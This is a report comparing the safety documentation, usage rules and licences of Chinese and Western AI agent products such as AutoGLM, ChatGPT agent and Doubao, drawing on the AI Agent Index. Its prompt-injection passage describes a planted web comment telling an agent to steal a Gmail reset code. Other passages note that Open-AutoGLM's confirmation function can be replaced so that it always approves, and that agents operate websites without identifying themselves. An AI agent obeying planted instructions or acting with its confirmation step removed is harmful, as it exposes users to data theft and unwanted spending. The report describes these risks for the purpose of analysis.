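# How Chinese and Western AI developers document the safety of agent products

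## Agent products and the documents that come with them

An agent product is a released AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, devices or accounts. It can tap through phone apps, fill in web forms, run code, send email and buy things. Companies in China, the United States and Europe sell such products and publish user rules, privacy terms, security papers and sometimes safety test results with them. What they publish differs from country to country, and law is one likely reason. Chinese developers give regulators documents that the public never sees in full, while American and European rules push some developers towards public disclosure. Disputes over who may operate another company's apps, and Chinese concern about operators who run many accounts at once, may also contribute.

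Agents and chatbots differ in degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, use software tools at least three times without help), change things on a computer as well as converse, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks.

Chinese usage is less settled. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) sorts the common terms into those built on *dàilǐ* (代理), a representative or proxy, and those that stress autonomy, such as *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), an "intelligent entity". The label "AI agent" also covers personalised characters that users chat with but that don't carry out tasks such as ordering lunch. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the characters on their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July 2026, and some users objected to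 losing a long-term companion (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

### Ordering a meal

A chatbot can suggest restaurants to a user who wants lunch delivered to the office, but the user still has to open the delivery app, pick a dish, check the address and pay. An agent can do those steps too. The project page for *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent from the Beijing developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) ordering a half-sugar Americano from Luckin Coffee through the delivery app Meituan.

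The most obvious risk is a wrong purchase. Z.ai's guide to a later version, *AutoGLM-Phone-Multilingual*, suggests asking the agent to reorder the user's most recent meal. If the user has moved since then, the agent may spend their money on a meal delivered to the old address. Staufer and colleagues note more generally that agents can cause harm directly, whereas chatbots often cause it when a person acts on their output.

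Agents can also leak data. An agent ordering lunch needs an address and perhaps access to a payment account. If it works from screenshots, it also captures anything else on the screen, such as a private message that arrives during the task.

Someone other than the user may try to steer the agent through prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check a calendar and recent emails. The agent then comes across a malicious comment on a web page, telling it to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. The attack can work because the model receives both the comment and the user's request as text, and may fail to tell whose instructions to follow.

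An agent can place a food order correctly and still put the user in breach of the delivery app's terms, if those terms forbid automated operation. The app's owner may then block the account.

### How agents see and act

How much each of these risks matters depends on how the agent reaches the restaurant. A phone agent reads a phone's screen and operates its apps by simulated taps and typing. Z.ai has released the code of one, and its README, *Open-AutoGLM*, sets out the loop:

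1. A program on the user's computer takes a screenshot of the phone.
2. It sends the picture and the user's request to a model that can read images.
3. The model returns one action, for example "launch eBay" or a tap at a pair of screen coordinates.
4. The program carries out the action through Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool for controlling an Android phone from a computer.
5. It takes a new screenshot and starts again, by default for at most 100 steps.

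The model can choose among ten actions. Nine are ordinary phone operations, such as launching an app, tapping, typing, swiping, going back and waiting. With the tenth, the model requests a takeover, handing control to the user for a step such as a login. Screenshots of payment and password pages often come out black, and *Open-AutoGLM* then requests a takeover too. Separately, the program can stop for a confirmation, which asks the user to approve a specific action before the agent takes it.

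A phone agent can run this loop without Meituan's cooperation, which makes it versatile but is also why app owners object. The agent sends the screenshots to wherever the model runs, which may be the user's own machine or a company's server.

An agent in a hosted browser runs much the same loop on the developer's computers. ChatGPT agent worked from screenshots of a virtual browser. It paused at logins so the user could take over, and captured no screenshots during that time. OpenAI has since withdrawn it in favour of ChatGPT Work, whose remote browser had tighter limits at launch. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could visit only public pages and could not sign in or pay. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can also work in the user's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where the user is already signed in. This gives up much of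 the separation a hosted browser provides.

Agents can also use a programming interface, a set of functions that a business offers to outside software, instead of operating an app through its screen. Alibaba opened its Qwen app to such connections in June 2026. KFC's agent there can take an order, look up branches, recommend coupons and remind the customer to collect the food, according to 钟 (2026), in *阿里千问全面开放第三方 Agent 和 Skill，肯德基、瑞幸等首批接入*. Because KFC has agreed to the arrangement, there is little question about whether its app's rules allow it. The agent could still place a wrong order or encounter a planted instruction. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, which covers functions that websites offer directly to ChatGPT, warns of data theft and prompt injection.

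Many products mix these methods. ByteDance's phone assistant, for example, uses both simulated taps and "supported tools", according to Ma's *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (2026).

### Developers and products in late 2026

The best-known Chinese phone agent is ByteDance's Doubao assistant. ByteDance released a consumer version on 14 September 2026, with the phone-operating function still in beta. Office agents have more users. By early November, Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work had passed eight million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

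Alibaba is working on several agent products. Besides the Qwen app, it has unveiled Qwen Intelligence, agent software for phone makers, which Zhang (2026) described on the company's news site in September in *Alibaba Launches Qwen Intelligence to Power Next-Generation Agentic Smartphones*. By October it was preparing a personal assistant for refunds and flight-delay claims, according to TechNode's *Alibaba prepares Qwen Go personal AI assistant for claims, bookings and shopping* (2026). Baidu and Ant Group are also trying to win business customers with work agents, according to *AI work agents*, Cao's (2026) report from a Shanghai conference in July. Smaller model developers are working on agents too. *From building models to task execution* (Chen, 2026) covers MiniMax's design agent and DeepSeek's Harness, a free framework for building agents.

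The American company OpenAI launched its Dots assistant in September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, and users set limits on what it may do alone (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its $20-a-month plan and to the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The survey by Staufer and colleagues, which stops at the end of 2025, covers other American products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Perplexity's Comet browser.

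Europe has fewer agent developers, and several sell mainly to businesses. The German company SAP builds agents into its business software, and n8n, also German, sells a tool that customers use to build their own automated workflows. Opera, a Norwegian company, makes Neon, a browser that acts on web pages. Mistral, in France, develops language models, many of them free to download, and sells an assistant and tools for building agents.

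Some firms are hard to classify as Chinese or Western. Manus became famous in 2025 as a Chinese agent. A startup in Wuhan developed it with Tencent's backing, a Singapore firm released it, and its corporate registration is in the Cayman Islands.

### The documents

Eight kinds of document recur across these companies. They have different readers, and only a few of them bind anyone.

| Document | What it contains | Written for | Whom it binds |
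|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Rules on what users may and may not do with a product | Users, and businesses that build on the product | Users, if the user agreement includes it |
| User agreement | Contract terms on payment, liability and suspension | Users | Both sides, within the limits of consumer law |
| Privacy policy | What data the developer collects, why, and how long it keeps them | Users and data protection authorities | Mainly the developer |
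| README or model card | How to install and run released code or a released model, with its intended uses | Programmers | Nobody by itself; the accompanying licence sets the legal terms |
| Security white paper | Encryption, access controls and certifications | Security staff at business customers | Nobody, unless a contract refers to it |
| Technical report | How the developer built the system and how well it performs | Researchers | Nobody |
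| System card | The risks, safety tests and safeguards of a model or product | Researchers, regulators and customers | Nobody directly, though false claims can have legal consequences |
| Safety framework | Which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, and what it does when they appear | Governments, the public and the developer's own staff | The developer, by its own promise, and in some places by law |

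Documents about "safety" can cover almost entirely different subjects. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* is written for companies deciding whether to connect their files to ChatGPT, and it covers permissions, encryption and administrators' controls. A safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deals with catastrophic risks from the underlying model and contains little about everyday errors, such as an agent placing the wrong lunch order.

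In a technical report, Liu and colleagues give AutoGLM a success rate of 89.7% on common tasks in popular Chinese apps and 36.2% on AndroidLab, a standard test of Android control. These figures measure capability and don't show whether failed attempts caused harm, such as losing a user's money.

Much of the detail about confirmations and takeovers is in help pages rather than in any of the eight. Developers revise these pages often, but not always thoroughly. OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent begins with a notice that the product is no longer available, yet further down it still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available". A document is evidence of what a developer wrote at some point. Only a test can establish whether the product pauses before paying, and Staufer and colleagues, who worked from public information, ran no such tests.

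### What open weights change

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can suspend a user, block a website or change when the agent stops to ask the user. OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT agent altogether because every session ran on computers it controlled.

Z.ai gave up most of that control in December 2025, when it released the weights of its phone agent. According to TechNode, the company said that hardware makers and developers could use the package to reproduce a working phone assistant on their own systems. The model card, *AutoGLM-Phone-9B*, warns that the project is for "research and educational purposes only" and forbids illegal data access and interference with other systems. It also places the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work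 if they keep the copyright notice, and this is hard to reconcile with the research-only limit. However a court interpreted these terms, Z.ai cannot see the phones that other people's copies are operating.

The *AutoGLM-Phone-9B* page on the hosting site Hugging Face showed 19,466 downloads in one month and listed eight compressed versions of the model. A volunteer conversion of the multilingual model for Apple computers, mlx-community's *AutoGLM-Phone-9B-Multilingual-4bit*, keeps the MIT label but omits the warning, though it refers readers to the original card.

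Confirmations are just as easy to remove. In *Open-AutoGLM*, the confirmation is a short function that shows the user a message and returns yes or no, and the README explains how to replace it. If the replacement always returned yes, the agent would go through sensitive steps without asking anyone. Z.ai can refuse service to people who rent the model from it, but not to people who run the model at home. When people rent the model from another host, that host decides whether to refuse service.

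Open release also lets users run the model locally, without sending screenshots of bank balances and private messages to any company, and lets outside researchers take the agent apart to see how it works. Western developers publish agent code too, including Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex, but that code normally calls a model on the company's own servers, so the company can still refuse a request or close an account. With AutoGLM-Phone-9B, the model itself can be downloaded, and existing copies would keep working even if Z.ai deleted the download page.

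## How much each side publishes

The AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, is the most detailed comparison of what agent developers disclose. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products, from its price to its safety test results, using only what was public by 31 December 2025. Of these products, 21 are American, five are Chinese, three are European, and one, Manus, is registered in the Cayman Islands.

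The Chinese agents in the index had little safety documentation. Only one of the five had a published safety or trust framework, compared with 14 of the other 25 agents. Only four products, all American, had a system card for the agent itself. But five agents is a very small sample, the index uses the word "framework" loosely, and most Western products also had little safety documentation.

### How the index was made

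Language models helped the researchers find 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to meet the index's definition of an agent, be open to the public and be usable without programming skills. It also had to matter in some way, for instance by drawing at least 10,000 searches or by coming from a company worth at least $1 billion. Agents from Baidu and Tencent were candidates but are not in the final list.

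Seven authors filled in the AI Agent Index's fields, each covering the same group of fields for every product. The same person therefore judged the guardrails of Claude Code and AutoGLM, and a second person reviewed each entry. They wrote "None found" where they found nothing public and "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist. According to the index's *Further Details* page, companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

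Yawen Duan of Concordia AI, an organisation in China, led the work on the Chinese agents, and two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage of safety frameworks, including any that existed only in Mandarin. This makes it less likely that the team, based mostly at American and British universities, missed a public Chinese framework. The team did not search in other languages, so it could have missed a document that SAP or n8n published only in German.

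Eight of the 45 fields concern safety:

- guardrails against harmful actions
- sandboxing, which means running the agent in a closed-off environment
- the kinds of risk the developer assessed
- the results of the developer's own safety tests
- testing by outsiders
- benchmark scores
- bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and other channels for reporting them
- known incidents

Each of the 30 products had eight fields, and 135 of the 240 fields (56%) were empty. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 products and no information about outside testing for 23. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer each had information in one.

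The totals are somewhat uncertain. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* puts the number of empty fields across the whole index at 198 of 1,350, while the paper puts it at 227. In most places, the paper lists four products with agent-specific system cards (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use), but its case study of ChatGPT Agent lists only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. According to the entry for Claude Code, its safety tests come from a section on agentic misuse in the system card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, which may explain why the case study leaves it out.

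Other scorecards, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, rate models or companies. Staufer and colleagues knew of only one scheme for agents comparable to their own, its 2024 predecessor.

### What five agents can establish

One of the five Chinese agents (20%) has a framework, compared with 14 of the other 25 (56%). Fisher's exact test gives the probability that the five Chinese agents would have one framework or none if nationality made no difference and the 15 frameworks were distributed at random among the 30 agents.

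1. There are 142,506 ways to pick five agents out of 30.
2. In 3,003 of them, all five come from the 15 agents without a framework.
3. In 20,475 of them (15 × 1,365), exactly one of the five has a framework.
4. Adding the last two figures and dividing by the first gives 23,478 / 142,506, or about 0.165.

Chance alone would leave the Chinese agents this far behind, or further, about one time in six. Counting equally lopsided results in their favour doubles that probability to about one in three (0.33). Researchers usually want a probability of one in 20 or less before they treat a difference as established.

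Five Chinese agents are too few to show whether Chinese and other developers behave alike or differently. With one success in five, the exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%, which includes the other group's 56%. The system cards are even weaker evidence, because if four of the 30 agents were picked at random to have one, there would be a 46% chance that none of the four was Chinese.

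The test also treats every product as independent, but products from the same company are not, because one company policy can cover all of them. The 25 non-Chinese products in the index come from only 17 companies, including five from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic.

The gap holds for these 30 products at the end of 2025, but it is a poor guide to Chinese agent developers in general or to the market a year later. The AI Agent Index does not include Tencent's WorkBuddy or ByteDance's Doubao Work, which now have millions of daily users. It covers ByteDance through UI-TARS-desktop and Alibaba through Mobile-Agent. Both are open-source projects, which makes them odd to compare with ChatGPT. The index's *Mobile-Agent* entry lists its users as "open-source users and researchers", and the annotators found no terms of service or privacy policy for it.

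### What counts as a framework

The only Chinese framework is Z.ai's. The index's AutoGLM entry lists two documents under that heading from Z.ai's platform for outside developers: a statement of self-discipline principles and a page on content safety. They differ in kind from the policies on dangerous capabilities that American labs publish, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

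Staufer and colleagues could include Z.ai because they also accept "company-wide safety documentation" in this field. That helps some Western companies too. They cite Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as an example, and the AI Agent Index entry for SAP's *Joule Agents* lists "Responsible AI at SAP". Alibaba's entry lists a research centre for AI governance, which Staufer and colleagues evidently did not accept, since they credit only one Chinese agent. They count 15 agents with a framework and ten with no documentation of one, so five fall somewhere in between, probably including Alibaba's.

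Because there are so few Chinese agents, each of these judgements changes the result a good deal, as does the decision to leave Manus out of the Chinese group.

| How the agents are classified | Chinese agents with a framework | Other agents with a framework | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1 of 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.16 |
| Z.ai's statements don't count | 0 of 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.03 |
| Alibaba's research centre counts too | 2 of 5 | 14 of 25 | 0.43 |
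| Manus is Chinese and has no framework | 1 of 6 | 14 of 24 | 0.08 |
| Manus is Chinese and has a framework | 2 of 6 | 13 of 24 | 0.33 |

The second row is the only one below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it isn't a fair comparison. A count that excludes Z.ai's statements because they don't cover dangerous capabilities should apply the same test to the Western documents, and some of the 14 would probably fail. The American labs might still come out ahead in a strict count, because they are the ones that publish such policies, but many other Western companies would have no documents that qualify.

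### Scores for individual products

The table below is based on the index's website entries for individual products. It counts a safety field as filled if the entry gives any information for it. Besides the entries already mentioned, the table uses the AI Agent Index's entries *Opera Neon*, *MiniMax Agent* and *Kimi OK Computer*.

| Product | Developer and country | Framework in the entry | Safety fields filled | What fills them |
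|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, US | Responsible Scaling Policy | 8 of 8 | Every field |
| Opera Neon | Opera, Norway | None found | 4 of 8 | Guardrails, sandboxing, bug bounty, one incident |
| Joule Agents | SAP, Germany | Responsible AI at SAP | 2 of 8 | Guardrails, bug bounty |
| Mobile-Agent | Alibaba, China | A governance research centre | 2 of 8 | Sandboxing, benchmarks |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax, China | None found | 2 of 8 | Benchmarks, and a note that tasks run on MiniMax's servers |
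| AutoGLM | Z.ai, China | Self-discipline and content-safety statements | 1 of 8 | Benchmarks |
| Kimi OK Computer | Moonshot AI, China | None found | 1 of 8 | Demonstrations |

These scores are crude. They count benchmark results, which measure what an agent can do and are the main reason the Chinese products score above zero. Moonshot's one filled field reads "Only demos". The incidents field is stranger, because a product gains a point when somebody finds a vulnerability in it. Opera's fourth point is for a prompt injection flaw reported through its bug bounty programme. Without those two fields, Claude Code scores six out of six, Opera three, SAP two, Alibaba and MiniMax one each, and Z.ai and Moonshot none.

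AutoGLM's score of one point also conflicts with the paper, which lists only Moonshot and Manus as tied for last. Two of AutoGLM's empty fields contain "None found" followed by a note on which technical reports the annotator checked. If the count treated fields as empty only when they contained that phrase alone, it would have included these two as filled.

The eight fields leave out some relevant information. Z.ai's entry notes elsewhere that AutoGLM needs the user's input for logins and payments, but the safety count does not include this safeguard. Alibaba's Mobile-Agent, by contrast, is one of four products with no documented way to stop a running agent. The other three, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agent builder, are Western.

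The European products don't form a group of their own. Opera describes fairly concrete protections for Neon: screening prompts for signs of malice, pausing before transactions and downloads, and keeping the agent off high-risk pages such as banking sites. SAP has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but describes its guardrails only in general terms. The annotators found no safety test results from either company. SAP and Alibaba have the same number of filled fields.

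### The large labs and everyone else

All 13 of the index's products for building business workflows come from outside China, and 69 of their 104 safety fields (66%) are empty. The share is 60% for the five browser agents, two of which are Chinese. It is lowest for the 12 chat products, at 44%, even though that group includes Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Manus.

By the counts above, those four products account for about 27 of the 42 empty chat fields. The other eight chat products, seven from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and one from Perplexity, have about 15 empty fields out of 64, or 23%. The four Chinese products in the table have 26 empty fields out of 32, or 81%.

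The Chinese products disclose less than Western business software, by about 15 percentage points, but the gap between that software and the big American labs' chat products is larger, at about 43 points. Twenty-five of the 30 products, including at least 20 of the 25 non-Chinese ones, have no published results from internal safety tests. Only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented outside testing.

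Some American developers publish little about the safety of their agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, is as autonomous as any product in the index, and users have little chance to intervene once it has started. Security researchers found several prompt injection flaws in it in 2025. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. HubSpot had a security firm try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results.

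The smaller Western developers can't all be equated with the Chinese ones, because most Western products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Opera, for example, relies mainly on OpenAI's and Google's models, so its customers can at least read what those companies publish about them. Chinese developers mostly run their own models, so if they publish no tests, no outside supplier has published any for them. Model documentation is only a partial substitute for product documentation, because testing a model alone can't show what happens once another company has given it a browser, a memory and access to someone's email.

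American labs have also drawn criticism. Staufer told the University of Cambridge that developers' broad frameworks "sound reassuring" but come with little of the evidence needed to understand the risks.

### Whether Manus is Chinese

Manus scored as low as any product in the index, so counting it as Chinese makes the Chinese record look worse. Staufer and colleagues classified it by place of incorporation, which is easy to check and puts Manus in the Cayman Islands. The Chinese government took a different view when the American company Meta bought Manus. In April 2026, the government ordered Meta to reverse the completed purchase, according to Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again*. The article also cites a Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China.

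The office that reviews foreign investment for security risks made the formal decision, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction* notes that the published text does not specify which entities, technology, data or staff made up the "Manus project", so the decision left unclear what made the company Chinese. The founders, core team and original research all came from mainland China, but the registration, headquarters and visible operations had moved to Singapore by the time of the sale. According to a University of Technology Sydney article (2026) written before the order, Beijing's position rests on the principle that a technology belongs where engineers wrote its code and trained its algorithms, regardless of where the holding company is.

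Neither test is obviously right. Manus belongs with the Chinese agents if the aim is to learn what habits Chinese engineers and founders bring with them, but it is a poor example of what Chinese law leads companies to publish, because a Singapore company sells it abroad. Its published documents resemble those of an American business software firm. Its security page offers a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate, two common forms of assurance about how a company protects data, and mentions encryption, penetration testing and background checks on employees. None of this covers how the agent behaves when a web page is designed to mislead it.

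### The Chinese reply

Chinese industry insiders argue that their companies reduce AI risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. They stress the importance of cultural context in *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, a South China Morning Post story from early 2026 published in The Star.

The argument is a stronger objection to the framework count than to the other safety fields. The framework field is modeled on American documents, and a Chinese company that puts its effort into satisfying a regulator has less reason to write a framework. But whether an agent runs in a sandbox, whether outsiders have tested it, and where to report a flaw matter as much to users in China as to users in the United States.

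The reply is also about what companies do, whereas the index covers what they publish. Both could be right, since Staufer and colleagues write that Chinese developers' compliance may not be documented in public. They found compliance with a recognised standard for only one of the five Chinese agents, again AutoGLM. Its entry lists three registrations with Chinese regulators, two for algorithms and one for a generative AI model. The same field is blank for Moonshot and MiniMax, although both companies offer AI services to the public in China, where such services generally have to be registered. It is more likely that the annotators found no registration mentioned in the products' documents than that the companies never registered. Even for Z.ai, the public can see the registration numbers but not the safety material that the company submitted to obtain them.

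## What users are forbidden to do

The Chinese developers in the AI Agent Index published few safety tests, but Chinese companies publish detailed rules for users. Their rules largely match OpenAI's on fraud, privacy and incitement to violence, but differ on political speech, how much a user may leave to an AI, and whether a user may hide that an AI is involved.

OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) is a short guide to a product the company has since withdrawn. Users of that product had also accepted OpenAI's general Usage Policies, so the guide may not mention everything that was forbidden. The Chinese texts are broader. Alibaba's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its AI products, including its open-source models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), in force since 12 November, covers users in mainland China. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) is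 a contract with a Singapore company that sells access to Z.ai's models.

The only American document in the table is OpenAI's, so the comparison can't show how these Chinese rules differ from Anthropic's, Google's or Mistral's.

| Topic | OpenAI (ChatGPT agent) | Alibaba | Moonshot AI (mainland China) | Z.ai (English terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and impersonation | Banned, with phishing and fake storefronts as examples | Banned | Fraud banned, as are accounts in someone else's name | Fraud, scams and spam banned |
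| Scraping and system interference | No bypassing of OpenAI's own limits and safeguards | No unauthorised data collection or interference with critical systems | No hacking or data theft, and no scripts that imitate manual use of Kimi | No bots or scraping to reach unauthorised data, including on other companies' services |
| Fake engagement and multiple accounts | No false reviews or testimonials | No multiple accounts to evade restrictions | No bulk registration | No manipulation of views, likes or shares |
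| High-stakes uses | No automated decisions in sensitive fields without a human; no automated trading | Professional review of medical, legal and financial output | No direct use of output for major decisions about people | No decision-making; no work that requires a professional qualification |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Only a general ban on illegal activity and violence | Weapons banned; no interference with power grids or voting machines | No military use, and no hacking tools | No military use, and no malicious programs |
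| Political content | No specific rule | No disinformation or conspiracy theories | No content against the constitution's basic principles, national unity or official heroes | No content for political campaigns |
| Hiding that an AI is acting | No concealing AI's role in tasks or interactions | No specific rule | No removing AI labels | No removing AI labels or passing off output as human work |
| Age | 18 or over | 18 or over, or parental consent | Minors need a guardian's consent and supervision | Minors should read the terms with a guardian |
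| Sanctions | No specific rule | No specific rule | Chinese and foreign sanctions apply | UN, US, EU and Chinese lists apply; six places excluded by name |

### Rules for speech and rules for actions

Many of Moonshot's prohibitions concern what people write. Users must not produce content that subverts state power, damages national honour or disparages "heroes and martyrs". A separate list of harmful content includes gossip, exaggerated headlines, improper comments on disasters and "vulgar, philistine, or kitsch content". Moonshot also forbids using homophones or garbled characters to get illegal speech past its filters. These rules will seldom affect an agent that orders lunch, but they could easily affect one that drafts and posts messages on social media.

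OpenAI's guide deals more with things that an agent might do, such as setting up a fake shop or trading shares. Moonshot's terms do contain one rule that matters directly to agents, a ban on any automated script, bot or scheduled task that imitates manual operation to use Moonshot's products automatically or in bulk. Moonshot sells an agent of its own, but another developer's phone agent would probably break this rule if it opened Kimi and typed in questions for its user.

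Alibaba's general policy covers all kinds of AI and does not contain the word "agent". The *Wukong Terms of Service* (2026) from DingTalk, an Alibaba business, has a narrower focus, covering "agentic and automation features" and connections to browsers and devices. Moonshot could also write separate terms for agents, since its general terms give precedence to separate agreements for particular functions.

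### Decisions that users may not hand over

A landlord might want an agent to read rental applications and reject the weakest. OpenAI forbids users from automating housing decisions without human involvement, so the landlord would have to take part. Moonshot tells users not to make decisions about a person's housing directly from Kimi's output. Alibaba requires a qualified professional to review high-risk decisions, but its examples are healthcare, law and finance, so it is unclear whether the rule covers housing.

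Z.ai's rule is the broadest. It bans using the service for "any decision-making activities" and mentions high-risk automated decisions in health, education and credit only as examples. Read literally, it would stop customers from letting an agent make even trivial decisions.

The ban predates the phone agent. It appears in Zhipu AI's *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024), the user agreement for the company's Chinese developer platform, which took effect in June 2024. Z.ai's launch post for the open release, AutoGLM, dates the agent's first version to October of that year. The company kept the ban in its English terms of April 2026, by which time it was offering developers a phone agent as a hosted model.

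A court might limit the clause to important decisions, because all its examples are important, though the phrase "including but not limited to" weakens that reading. Z.ai has little commercial reason to enforce the ban against people ordering food, but the clause gives it grounds to cut off almost any customer who runs an agent.

OpenAI's rule on investments is also strict, though much narrower. Users must not automate stock trades or other investment transactions, and the guide makes no exception for trades that a person has approved.

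### Hiding the AI

OpenAI forbids users from misrepresenting or concealing "the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions". This protects people who never chose to deal with an agent. If an agent emails a restaurant to ask about a table, its user may not pretend that a person wrote the message. It's less clear whether a user who doesn't mention the agent is concealing its role.

The Chinese rules mostly concern content labels. By default, Moonshot adds a visible "AI-Generated" mark to Kimi's output and a hidden one to the file's data, and it forbids users to remove either. Z.ai has a similar rule and also bans presenting AI output as human work. That ban would cover the email to the restaurant if the user claimed to have written it. A hidden mark in an image file would not show the restaurant's staff who is negotiating with them.

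The AI Agent Index reports the same gap in the AutoGLM app. Z.ai stated that it had built the labels required by Chinese rules into the product and its output. The Index found no information on how the agent identifies itself to people other than its user, and the agent seemed to operate websites as a person would, without marking its requests as automated.

### What binds a commercial user of Open-AutoGLM

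Z.ai warns that *Open-AutoGLM* is for research only, bans illegal uses and "system interference", and refers readers to separate Terms of Use. A business would look there for permission to sell a product, but the "Terms of Use" link on the *AutoGLM-Phone-9B* model card leads to a file named privacy_policy.txt.

The licences are much clearer. According to the launch post, all the code is under Apache-2.0, which allows commercial use, as does the models' MIT licence. Apache-2.0 adds conditions, such as marking changed files, and ends a user's patent rights if they bring a patent suit over the software. Neither licence limits the purposes for which people may use the work.

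The research-only warning arguably binds commercial users anyway. Z.ai put it near the top of the README and the model card, where anyone downloading the agent is likely to see it. A court could treat it as a condition that users accepted, or as evidence that Z.ai did not intend the licences to cover commercial products.

Z.ai's launch post makes that argument weak. In it, the company says it hopes to see teams build "truly AI-Native phones" with AutoGLM, tells readers they can use it as "ready-made infrastructure", and describes the agent handling sales and customer service. A phone maker that built on AutoGLM in response could show the court the post as well as the licences.

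The company had also restricted commercial use in a licence before. Zhipu AI's licence for GLM-4-9B, an earlier language model, allowed free academic research but required commercial users to register. The company could have used similar terms for AutoGLM but chose two standard licences without them. Courts in different countries may weigh a warning differently, but Z.ai would probably struggle to enforce the research-only limit against a business that had followed the licences.

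The ban on illegal uses matters less, because a business that steals data with the agent breaks the law whatever its licence allows. "System interference" is vaguer, and the README doesn't define it. An app's owner might use the term for automated taps that overload its service, or even for taps it merely dislikes.

Much depends on where the business runs the model:

- **On Z.ai's servers.** The customer accepts the English terms, including the bans on decision-making, political campaign content and manipulated likes.
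- **On another company's servers.** The README names two other hosts, Novita AI and Parasail. The customer's contract is then with the host, which may have different rules.
- **On the business's own machines.** The customer has no hosting contract. The licences still apply, as do the law and the terms of the apps that the agent operates.

A separate user agreement, which the AI Agent Index dates to July 2025, covers people who use Z.ai's finished AutoGLM app. Z.ai therefore has several sets of rules for closely related agents, and the strictest apply to the customers it can most easily monitor.

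### Different rules for different markets

Alibaba forbids users from inferring "the emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education ...". The EU's AI Act bans AI systems for this purpose in almost the same words, and Alibaba very probably took the phrase from there.

The AI Act exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons, whereas Alibaba exempts any use that "applicable laws and regulations" permit. An employer in a country with no such ban could argue that local law permits monitoring employees' moods. On that reading, Alibaba's rule adds no restriction beyond local law.

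Moonshot's terms for mainland China have no similar rule. The European wording suggests that Alibaba wrote its English policy with foreign customers in mind. But a Chinese policy could contain the same clause, so the wording doesn't show that Alibaba gives Chinese customers different rules.

Z.ai's Chinese and English agreements can be compared more directly because both govern developers' access to its models. Customers of the Chinese platform contract with the Beijing company, and those who accept the English terms contract with the Singapore company.

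| Subject | Chinese agreement (June 2024) | English terms (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | No undermining state religious policy or promoting cults and "feudal superstition" | No undermining freedom of religion |
| The state | No opposing the constitution's basic principles, subverting state power or damaging national honour | No harming the national interests of any country |
| Political activity | No inciting illegal assemblies, marches or demonstrations | No content for political campaigns |
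| Apps built on the models | Developers must handle algorithm filing and safety assessments themselves | Developers must follow applicable law, label AI output and keep logs |
| Business customers' data | The company may use it to improve services unless the two sides agree otherwise | The company will not use their content for this without explicit agreement |
| Minors | Free functions only, for study or research, with a guardian's consent | Should read the terms with a guardian |
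| Disputes | Chinese law, and the court where Zhipu is based | Singapore law, and arbitration in Singapore |

The contrast is clearest in the row on religion, where the Chinese agreement protects the state's religious policy while the English one protects believers' freedom. The Chinese list of banned content ends with the "seven bottom lines", which include the socialist system, the national interest and the truthfulness of information. Elsewhere, the Chinese agreement names 11 laws and regulations that users must obey, from the criminal law to the rules on algorithms and generative AI.

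Despite these differences, the two versions share much of their text. Both ban using the service for decision-making, for work that requires professional qualifications, and for training competing models. Both also require people who use the service abroad to comply with American and European law. The company seems to have started from one template and changed the parts that depend on the market.

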